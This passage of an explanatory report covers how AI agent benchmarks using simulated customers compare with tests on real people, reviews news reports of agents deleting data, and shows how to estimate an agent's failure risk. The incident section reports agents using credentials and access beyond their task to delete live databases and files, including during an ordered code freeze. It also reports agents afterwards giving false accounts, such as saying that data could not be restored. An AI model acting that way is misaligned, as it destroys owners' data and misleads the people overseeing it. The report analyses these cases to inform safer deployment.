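| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0 | 58.8 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 64.4 | 59.9 |

The average ranges from 64.4% to 79.6%, and the retail score alone varies by 30 points. Each average has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so chance can't explain the whole range, though it could explain many of the smaller gaps. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range of averages shrinks by about half, to 7.6 points.

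In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. The most common violation, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent asked for it. One user opened the conversation with its name and phone number, although it had been instructed to wait. This had no consistent effect on whether the agent succeeded, but it made the agent's work easier. In successful runs with such users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions. These successes therefore don't show that the agent would have asked for the details if the user had waited.

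Users abandoned or changed their goal much less often, in 134 cases, but this lowered the agent's success rate far more, by about 52 points on average.

The agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the simulated user performed. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 94.7% on phone support whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user, but Sonnet met all its criteria in 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. Price is also a poor guide, since Sonnet cost about ten times as much per conversation as Gemma 31B and followed its instructions less often.

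The grading missed some violations. On the phone tasks, a program can check whether the user took the required actions. It found 54 runs with a missing action, and in 23 of these the grading model had passed the user on every criterion. The 24.4% is approximate because the same model wrote and applied the criteria, and one author checked only a small sample by hand.

Jain and Sandhu also stress that a simulated user can follow its instructions without behaving like a real customer. Many real customers give their name and order number before anyone asks. Only a test with people can show which simulated users produce realistic failure rates.

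### Real people in the simulator's place

Two research teams ran such tests in 2026. In the larger one, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The researchers then replaced the people with 31 models.

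GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models simulating the user, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Its failure rate was 22.2% with that model and 36.4% with people, so the odds of failure were twice as high with people.

Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote as customers may explain this. Of the human customers' messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used polite phrases in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. In one task, returning an air purifier, the person gave just a name and postcode, had to try again when the login failed, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o explained its request in full sentences and needed three. Simulated users also tended to suggest an alternative after a setback, while people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves.

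Some simulated users produced success rates close to those with human users. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between success rates with people and with each model as the user. The average gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, only slightly less than GPT-4o differed from people.

Seshadri and colleagues, whose comparison of simulated users is described earlier, also tested a smaller set of 18 retail tasks with a wider range of people. About 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers had first run every retail task five times with GPT-4o as the user. They chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five, so the average success rate with the simulated user was 50% by design.

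With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower than with the simulated user. But some groups of tasks had larger gaps, in both directions. On tasks the agent failed all five times with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

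The first of these gaps is probably exaggerated. The simulated rates appear to come from the same five runs used to choose the tasks, and an agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. The agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. That can't explain why people did so much worse on the moderately hard tasks, although there were only three of these.

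The gap also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English, which matches the simulated user's average. It succeeded with 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, and with 33.4% of those aged 55 or over. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

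Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues inspected 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated users, the agent was at fault in 49% of the failures and the user in 40%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24% and the user in 62%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and could overlook the need to help customers who misread a question or answer only half of it.

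Both studies asked people to play a role, and someone pretending to want a refund may give up sooner than someone who is owed 36 euros. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed conversations in which participants played their role carelessly, which may have made the remaining conversations more orderly than those in a real shop. Neither study tested people with an agent newer than GPT-5.2, so the size of the gap for today's strongest models is unknown.

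### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling a model to act more like a person can make the test less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and held back more details, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do. Over 50 tasks, its average gap from the human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

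*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found the same problem with more elaborate methods. It compared simulated users with 483 of the human conversations from that study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 mini as an ordinary simulated user, the agent's success rate was within 9 points of that figure. One method of writing personalities for the simulated users made the conversations much harder to tell apart from human ones, but widened the gap in success rate to 22 points.

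Their own method learns from recorded conversations how people differ from simulated users, and turns those differences into instructions for the model. It narrowed the gap from 21 to 12 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite but made no real difference for GPT-5.4 mini. Evaluators therefore have to check separately whether a simulated user's style is realistic and whether it produces realistic failure rates.

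### When simulated users flatter an agent and when they hurt it

A capable general-purpose model simulating the user usually makes the agent look better than it would with real customers. It supplies details early, stays cooperative after mistakes and rarely misunderstands a question. It overestimates performance most for customers who write least like the model. A simulated user with its own tools may also solve the problem without the agent's help. For this reason, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used only the retail tasks from τ²-bench, where the user has no tools.

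A simulated user that can't stay in its role makes the agent look worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, and GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. The simulated user's mistakes also affect the scores of strong agents most, because those agents make few mistakes of their own.

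These effects can cancel out, so a simulated score close to the human one may still misrepresent particular tasks or customers. If the shop runs a current English-language test with a capable model as the user, it should expect a higher failure rate with real customers. The two human studies suggest the rate would be between a few points and 14 points higher.

### What to ask of a published score

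A reader should first find out which model played the user and whether every agent in the comparison faced the same one. Jain and Sandhu's results show that a lead of 5 or 10 points can come entirely from an easier simulated user. A ranking that holds across several simulated users is more convincing, though they may all be too helpful.

Success rates also depend on the version of the tasks. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answers or contradictory rules. Yano and colleagues still found faults in about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in a later, revised version. In some, the user's instructions don't specify which payment card to use, so the agent passes only if it guesses the expected one. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, even though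 the repaired versions were in Japanese.

The score also depends on which runs it leaves out. τ-bench's software treats an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and drops the run if the fault persists. When Yano and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's changed by 2 points.

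An agent may reach the correct final state without satisfying the customer. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 71% of the runs that failed τ-bench's check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgement can be wrong, because the check may reject a valid solution and a customer can't see whether the agent actually issued a refund.

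A test with real people is the most useful thing to look for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could do the same with a few dozen typical requests and testers who include customers who write briefly, speak different dialects or don't know their order number.

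## What reports of agent mishaps show

The tests described above count failures on systems where mistakes do no real damage. When an agent damages a company's live data or someone's own files, the evidence is usually a social media post, some news stories and perhaps a statement from a supplier. These reports can't show how often agents fail, but they can show how one wrong step leads to a large loss. In the best-documented cases, the agent had access to live data that its task did not involve, and its deletions took effect immediately. In several cases, the agent or the owner said the loss was permanent, but the data turned out to be recoverable.

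### A test-environment task that deleted PocketOS's live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in the coding program Cursor, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud company.

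The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent found that a login credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk. This required an API token, a long password that a program sends with its calls, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent ran one command, and the API deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

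When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why it made that choice. The agent also quoted a safety rule it had broken. The quoted text forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that records the history of a project's files, and doesn't mention databases.

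The backups disappeared along with the volume. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and writes that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Newer clients were still paying through the payment service Stripe but were missing from the restored database, and he expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

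A few days later, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's computer and that the API immediately deleted a live volume, but he disputes that the data was gone. He says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway recovered all the data. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also reports that the data came back, after more than 30 hours of disruption.

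The two parties therefore agree on which step caused the damage. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the safety rules and the harm to clients, and Railway is the only source for the off-site backups. Each had a reason to blame the other, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

### Why one token mattered more than the number of tools

An agent with a command line can call any service it can find a credential for, and do anything that credential permits, however few tools the harness lists. Neither account gives the number of tools the PocketOS agent could see, but the number would have made little difference. If Cursor had offered only a command line, the agent could still have deleted the same volume with the same command. Railway would have refused the call if the token had worked only in staging, regardless of how many tools the agent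 had.

The token in this case covered the whole account, but Railway also offered narrower ones. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project or a single environment within it. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. A developer writing in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* tried the process independently and found no step for limiting what a token could do.

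Even the narrowest of these tokens might not have prevented the deletion. The token was meant for managing web addresses, and if those belonged to the live product, it would have needed access to the live environment. Crane writes that Railway doesn't restrict tokens by operation. If so, a token limited to the live environment could still have been used to delete the live volume. Only a token limited to changing web addresses would have worked for the task without this risk.

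The same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose its agent has four tools plus a command line on a computer where a settings file contains the payment provider's main key. The agent can then do anything the key allows, which may include changing the bank account that receives the shop's money. An agent with several hundred tools and a key that can only refund a customer's original card may choose the wrong tool more often, but its worst mistake will probably cost less.

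Railway's *lock down production project* guide points out that the damage a leaked token can do depends on its scope, and the same is true of a token an agent finds. Railway also offers an MCP server that gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects a user selects. Abdelwahab argues that an agent can't go rogue through this server. But the server doesn't protect a customer if the agent finds a broader token elsewhere and uses it from a command line, as happened at PocketOS.

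### A deletion during a code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent still ran commands that deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database, according to posts by Lemkin that Fortune reported.

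This case is better supported than most because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production (live) database. He wrote that this should never be possible. It happened because Replit did not yet automatically separate development and production databases. Masad later announced automatic separation, better rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

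Much of the rest comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own statements. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. This seems to conflict with Masad's confirmation, though Lemkin may have meant only that the data still existed somewhere. The article doesn't identify the command that caused the damage, so readers can't tell whether a confirmation step would have helped.

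The freeze was an instruction. The agent still had access to the live database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it.

### Lecture notes and 48,000 project files

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces Claude's message in Polish. In it, Claude said that the deletion was an accident, that the files could not be restored, and that it had checked the page numbers and found one wrong reference. Claude had not edited the notes as asked.

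The message was wrong about the files, which Baude later recovered through the storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The account of the deletion comes from Baude alone, though he gave his name and posted what Claude had written. Neither article explains which command removed the files. The job required changing numbers in the notes, but the agent evidently could also delete files, including a syllabus for a different year.

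The evidence for a larger loss in September 2026 is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a Reddit post, since deleted, in which an anonymous developer wrote that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had done most of the work of repairing software for analysing old stock-options data when it had to rebuild a test environment. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and emptied them, which deleted the live files they pointed to.

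The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, which would have been the obvious way to recover the files. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. SC Media UK took the story from TechRadar, so both articles depend on a single post, whose author can no longer be questioned. The mechanism is still plausible, because deletion programs that follow links can cause this damage whether a person or an agent runs them.

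### A television season with no confirmed agent

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story under a headline that presents the agent's role as fact. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

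TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed a failed backup and human error, "not AI". She denied that an AI agent had acted independently, but added that most production companies now use AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that these comments did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement.

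This incident should therefore not count as an agent failure on present evidence. TV4 may prefer an ordinary explanation to an embarrassing one, but a named person has given its account, while the claim about the agent comes from anonymous sources. The raw footage survived, and the company has to edit the season again for a premiere in 2027.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five features of the agent's surroundings.

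| Case | Access beyond the task | Test and live systems mixed | Deletion without confirmation | Backups beside the data | Wrong belief about state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, a token for the whole account | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Railway had off-site copies | Took a live volume for a staging one |
| Replit | Yes, the live database | Yes | Yes, despite the freeze | Not reported; rollback worked | Said rollback was impossible |
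| Lecture notes | Yes, files outside the task | Not relevant | Yes, the owner was at lunch | No, Dropbox had copies | Said the files were lost |
| 48,000 files | Yes, live files behind links | Yes | Apparently | Yes, the Git history | Took links for folders |
| Swedish season | No agent confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the backup failed | Unknown |

In the PocketOS and Windows cases, the agent would have done no harm if it had been right about the state of the system, since deleting a staging volume or clearing a test folder is ordinary work. The commands were dangerous only because the test systems were connected to live data. A benchmark that gives the agent a single isolated copy of everything can't produce this kind of failure.

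The wrong statements in the Replit and lecture-note cases came after the loss, but they could have made it permanent if the owner had believed them and stopped looking for a copy.

### What made a loss reversible

Before the incident, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, the company's website for managing projects, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. The interface therefore affected how much harm one failure did, while the comparisons described earlier measured how often agents fail through each interface. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups.

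A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within that time. PocketOS noticed at once because its clients could not work. If an agent deleted an archive that a business opens only once a year, at tax time, the delay would run out before anyone looked.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it too. The Dropbox copies and Railway's off-site backups survived, but the Git history was lost because it was part of the same project. A backup must also work when someone needs it, and the one in Sweden didn't, regardless of who deleted the season.

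Restoring lost data doesn't undo everything that happened while it was missing. Railway's recovery came too late for the rental companies whose customers had arrived on Saturday morning. Restoring an old copy can also create errors, as it did when Stripe clients were paying for accounts that no longer existed. Some agent actions can't be reversed from a backup. The shop can restore a deleted customer record, but it can't recall an email, and it may have to ask a customer to return a refund.

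### Why these reports give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of tasks that agents attempted. Ten reported deletions would be one in 100,000 tasks if agents had attempted a million, and one in 100 million if they had attempted a billion. The news stories don't include even a rough count of tasks, and no outsider has the figures.

For the same reason, the reports can't be used to rank models. PocketOS, Baude and the anonymous developer all used Claude models. That could mean Claude is more likely to delete things than other models are, or only that many people give it access to their files.

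The features in the table have a similar problem. Suppose that eight in ten reported deletions involved an agent with a needlessly broad credential. If eight in ten agents that never deleted anything also have one, the odds ratio is 1 and a broad credential doesn't predict deletions. If only four in ten have one, the odds ratio is 6. The reports describe only the agents that caused damage, so we can't tell from them which is true. The case against broad credentials doesn't depend on these statistics, because a service will refuse a call that a token doesn't permit.

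News coverage also favours dramatic losses. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a good headline, especially if the agent wrote an apology, and the articles on Replit and Baude both mention an apology in their headlines. The Swedish story spread before anyone had confirmed that an agent was involved.

Quiet errors rarely become news because often nobody notices them. In Li's experiments with ambiguous timeouts, agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. A customer who receives 40 euros instead of 36 may never mention it. Suppose that in one year agents wipe 20 databases and issue 200,000 wrong refunds, and the press reports half of the wiped databases but only one in 100,000 of the wrong refunds. Readers would see ten stories about databases and two about refunds, although wrong refunds were 10,000 times as common. The wiped databases might still cost more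 in total, but readers couldn't tell that from the stories.

### Collections of incidents

Several organisations collect such reports, which makes them easier to search, but the collections still lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has a summary and an explanation, both labelled as AI-generated. The summary says the agent deleted all backups but doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. The entry also lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental companies.

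The AI Incident Database holds a press article on the same event, based on Crane's post. Techzine also relied on his account and reported that some of the data could not be recovered. All three mostly repeat Crane's first description, though a reader might mistake them for independent confirmation. Anyone who counts incidents has to trace each report to its origin, merge duplicates and look for later corrections.

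Commercial collections need the same checks, and the collector may also have a financial interest. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells software for controlling agents and benefits if the problem looks large. Even if all 188 cases are genuine and distinct, the count can't show whether agents fail once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

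## Estimating a task's failure risk before the agent starts

The shop has to decide whether to let its agent handle refunds next week, but it can't get a failure rate from incident reports, and published experiments measure one only for other people's tasks. Auditors similarly have to judge where a company's accounts are likely to be wrong before checking them. The shop can take a sensible list of questions from their method, but no numbers. It can get rough numbers from published experiments and better ones from a pilot of a few hundred runs.

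### Inherent risk as auditors use it

The rules for this step come from *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2019). Singapore's version, *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from the country's accountancy institute (ISCA, 2021), defines inherent risk as how susceptible an item in the accounts is to a material error (one large enough to matter) before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time.

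The standard names five inherent risk factors: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to bias or fraud by management. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives the audit of a large multinational insurance group as an example of complexity. Installing an important new IT system is an example of change, and a pending lawsuit is one of uncertainty.

The auditor then places each risk on the standard's "spectrum of inherent risk", which runs from lower to higher. The position depends on both the likelihood of an error and its magnitude (IAASB, *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide*, 2022). An unlikely error can therefore rank high if it would be very large.

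The 2019 revision also requires auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately. If an auditor doesn't plan to test whether the controls work, the risk of a material error is the inherent risk, according to a fact sheet from XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards board. Under the same rule, if a manager approves every refund but nobody has tested how many wrong refunds the manager catches, the shop would estimate the failure rate as if there were no approval step. If a test shows that the manager catches four in five wrong refunds, a 13% failure rate before approval becomes 2.6% after it.

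The five features of an agent's surroundings fit these factors fairly well.

| Feature | Closest risk factor | What the shop can record in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent sees | Complexity | Number of tools, and how many resemble a needed one |
| Systems that hold the state | Complexity | Number of systems to update, and which record counts if they disagree |
| Interface | Complexity | Share of the needed operations that the interface offers |
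| External services | Change, uncertainty | Whether the agent can look up a lost request, and recent changes to the service |
| User | Uncertainty, subjectivity | Details usually missing from requests |

Fraud has a counterpart too, in customers who make false claims and attackers who hide instructions in tool definitions.

A table like this helps the shop notice risks, but two managers could fill it in identically and still disagree about how risky the task is. Auditors have the same difficulty. The IAASB revised the standard partly because a review had found that auditors were inconsistent in the number and nature of the significant risks they identified.

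### Putting effects on one scale

To compare the features, the shop needs their effects in the same unit. Odds ratios suit this better than percentage points, which don't transfer well between tasks. A feature that adds 15 points to a failure rate of 20% can't add 15 points to a rate of 90%. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, so the resulting failure rate always stays between 0 and 100%.

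For example, when GPT-5.4 was given the full tool list in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, it failed 12.8% of tasks with no extra tools and 16.7% with 1,500 irrelevant ones added. Its odds of failure rose from 0.147 to 0.200, an odds ratio of 1.37. The next table converts this and other results from earlier sections to odds ratios.

| Change | Model | Failure rate (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
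| 1,500 irrelevant tools added | GPT-5.4 | 12.8 to 16.7 | 1.37 |
| 1,500 irrelevant tools added | GPT-5.1 | 24.7 to 34.7 | 1.62 |
| Operations missing from a command-line tool | GPT-5.5 | 30.7 to 51.8 | 2.4 |
| One ambiguous server error | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 1.12 |
| One ambiguous server error | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 to 20.9 | 3.3 |
| Agent has to ask the user for information | GPT-5.5 | 21.9 to 58.2 | 5.0 |
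| Different simulated user | GPT-5.5 | 20.4 to 35.6 | 2.2 |

The table has no row for the number of systems because no published experiment has varied it alone. The rows come from different tasks and mostly different models, so they can't be used to rank the features. Still, they suggest that a fairly strong model has less trouble with a long list of irrelevant tools than with a missing operation or an unclear request.

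The last row, from Jain and Sandhu, shows how much a test score can change when only the simulated user changes. It does not measure how much harder real customers make the work. It also compares the highest and lowest of seven results, which exaggerates the typical difference. Without the lowest result, the odds ratio is about 1.5.

If all the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 1.0 to 1.9 for GPT-5.4's ratio of 1.37 and about 1.3 to 2.1 for GPT-5.1's ratio of 1.62.

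### An earlier attempt: METR's messiness factors

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has tried to rate tasks by features that make them hard. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) suspected that their test tasks were tidier than real work. They rated two sets of tasks: HCAST, software tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks that take about eight hours.

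Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks using 16 yes-or-no questions. These included whether the environment changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing, whether the task requires information the agent couldn't know in advance, and whether the agent lacks a way to check its answer along the way. Another was whether a weaker but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.

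The number of yes answers is the task's messiness score. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Some questions, especially those about changing environments and missing information, overlap with the features discussed here. None covers the number of tools or the type of interface, and no task required a mouse.

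Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the researchers controlled for length. They predicted each task's success rate from the time it takes a skilled person, then compared the messiness score with the gap between the actual and predicted rates. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1% lower. It isn't clear whether this means 8.1 percentage points, because the paper defines the gap in one place as a plain difference and in another as a share of the predicted rate. The messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.25).

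Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. They expect the adjustment for messiness to work less well for much older or newer models. Agents improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

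One of their experiments shows that a sensible rating can wrongly predict which version of a task an agent will fail more often. An agent had to find a fact in a folder of documents, and its prompt began "According to the AR report". The researchers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and told the agent only that the answer was in one of them. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the model o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. It searched more widely when it didn't have that clue.

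Later work is mostly about how to interpret these results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites a follow-up in which agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have used the messier half of the tasks for its headline result, because none of the models then tested succeeded on more than 30% of them.

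The correction for task length may also need revising. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's newer set of 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues had assumed a steady rise, so a better-fitting curve could change the 8.1% figure.

*Messier* (2026) tried to predict difficulty from text instead of ratings. A program read each task's instructions and estimated how hard the task was relative to others in the same benchmark. It scored 0.263 for accuracy, against −0.081 for a simple baseline. Adding the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and available actions raised the score only to 0.298. Written descriptions therefore help somewhat, but they can't replace running the agent.

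### A worked estimate for the shop

Suppose the shop gave the agent a short tool list and recorded 100 refund runs, of which the agent failed 10. The shop now wants to connect its accounting, warehouse and marketing software, which would add 1,500 tools, and show the agent all of them.

The starting rate should come from tasks of similar length, because agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, as they did in *OSWorld 2.0*. Here the past runs were also refund tasks, so 10% is a reasonable starting point.

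A failure rate of 10% means odds of 10/90, or 0.111. If the shop's model responds to the extra tools as GPT-5.4 did, the odds become 0.111 × 1.37, or 0.152, which is a failure rate of 0.152/1.152, or about 13%. With GPT-5.1's ratio, the failure rate would be about 15%.

The range around 13% has to reflect uncertainty in both the starting rate and the odds ratio. Ten failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true starting rate of roughly 5% to 18%, and the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.9. The shop can combine these uncertainties using the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a ratio then becomes addition. On that scale, the standard errors are 0.33 for the starting rate and 0.16 for the odds ratio. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.37, which gives a range of about 7% to 24%.

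About four fifths of that uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the starting rate, so the shop would learn more by recording a few hundred more ordinary refunds than by finding a better study of tool lists. The range is also too narrow, because it assumes that the shop's model, harness and tools behave like those in the experiment. If the catalogue contains look-alike tools such as "create credit note", the true rate may be higher.

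At a 13% failure rate, the agent would fail about 130 of every 1,000 refunds. Suppose that 95% of these failures leave the refund undone, at a cost of 4 euros in staff time, and the other 5% pay the wrong amount or the wrong customer, at a cost of 60 euros. Failures would then cost the shop an average of 6.80 euros each, or about 880 euros per 1,000 refunds, with a range from about 480 to 1,630 euros.

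A rare disaster hardly affects the failure rate but can add a lot to the cost. Suppose the agent's key also lets it change the shop's bank account, and it does so by mistake once in 100,000 runs, at a cost of 50,000 euros. This adds 500 euros per 1,000 refunds. No affordable test could measure a rate that low, so the shop would do better to give the agent a key without that permission, for the reasons the PocketOS case illustrates.

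### Why the ratios should not be multiplied together

Extending this calculation to more factors gives estimates that don't mean much. Suppose the payment provider sometimes returns an ambiguous error and customers often leave out details. Multiplying the ratios for tools, errors and questions (1.37 × 3.3 × 5.0) raises a 10% failure rate to about 71%. If the shop uses Claude Fable 5.1's ratio for the server error instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the result is 46%.

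The same change can have very different effects on different models and harnesses. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the full tool list with on-demand lookup, without adding any irrelevant tools, the odds of failure rose by a factor of 1.2 for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.1. In another harness, they rose by a factor of 2.6 for GPT-5.1. An odds ratio measured in one setup could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in another.

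The ratio also depends on the tasks. In Jain and Sandhu's test, replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with GPT-5.4 mini as the simulated user multiplied GPT-5.5's odds of failure by 2.2 overall, but by 5.4 on retail tasks, 4.1 on airline tasks and 3.2 on phone support. It made no difference on banking tasks.

Finally, multiplying works only if each feature has the same effect whether or not the others are present. A long tool list might do more harm after a lost reply, because the agent then has to find the tool that looks up a refund. It might do less harm if the agent would have failed those runs anyway. Separate studies can't show which is true, because each one changes a single feature.

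### A pilot that switches features on and off

A better method is to test the features together on the shop's own tasks. For example, to test the effects of tool list length and lost replies from the payment provider, the shop could set up four conditions: a short or long tool list, each with either normal replies or one lost reply per run. It would take 100 different requests from its records and run each one once in every condition, restoring the starting state before each run and keeping everything else the same.

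The tasks should also stay the same length. The shop can check this by counting the fewest actions needed for each, as Wang and colleagues did for HORIZON. A lost reply will still require one extra lookup, which is part of what the pilot measures.

The choice of requests matters as much as the number. Under ISCA's standard, auditors must not favour evidence that supports what they already believe. For the shop, this means drawing requests at random, including the badly written ones, rather than picking those the agent handled well in a demonstration.

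Suppose the pilot produces these failure rates.

| | Normal replies | One lost reply |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool list | 8% | 15% |
| Long tool list | 11% | 30% |

The long list multiplies the odds of failure by 1.4 when replies are normal and by 2.4 when one is lost. If the effects of the long list and a lost reply multiplied, the failure rate in the last cell would be about 20% instead of 30%. But with only 100 runs per cell, chance could easily explain this difference. If the shop plans to show the agent every tool and its provider often loses replies, it can still use the 30% in the last cell directly, with a range of about 22% to 40%.

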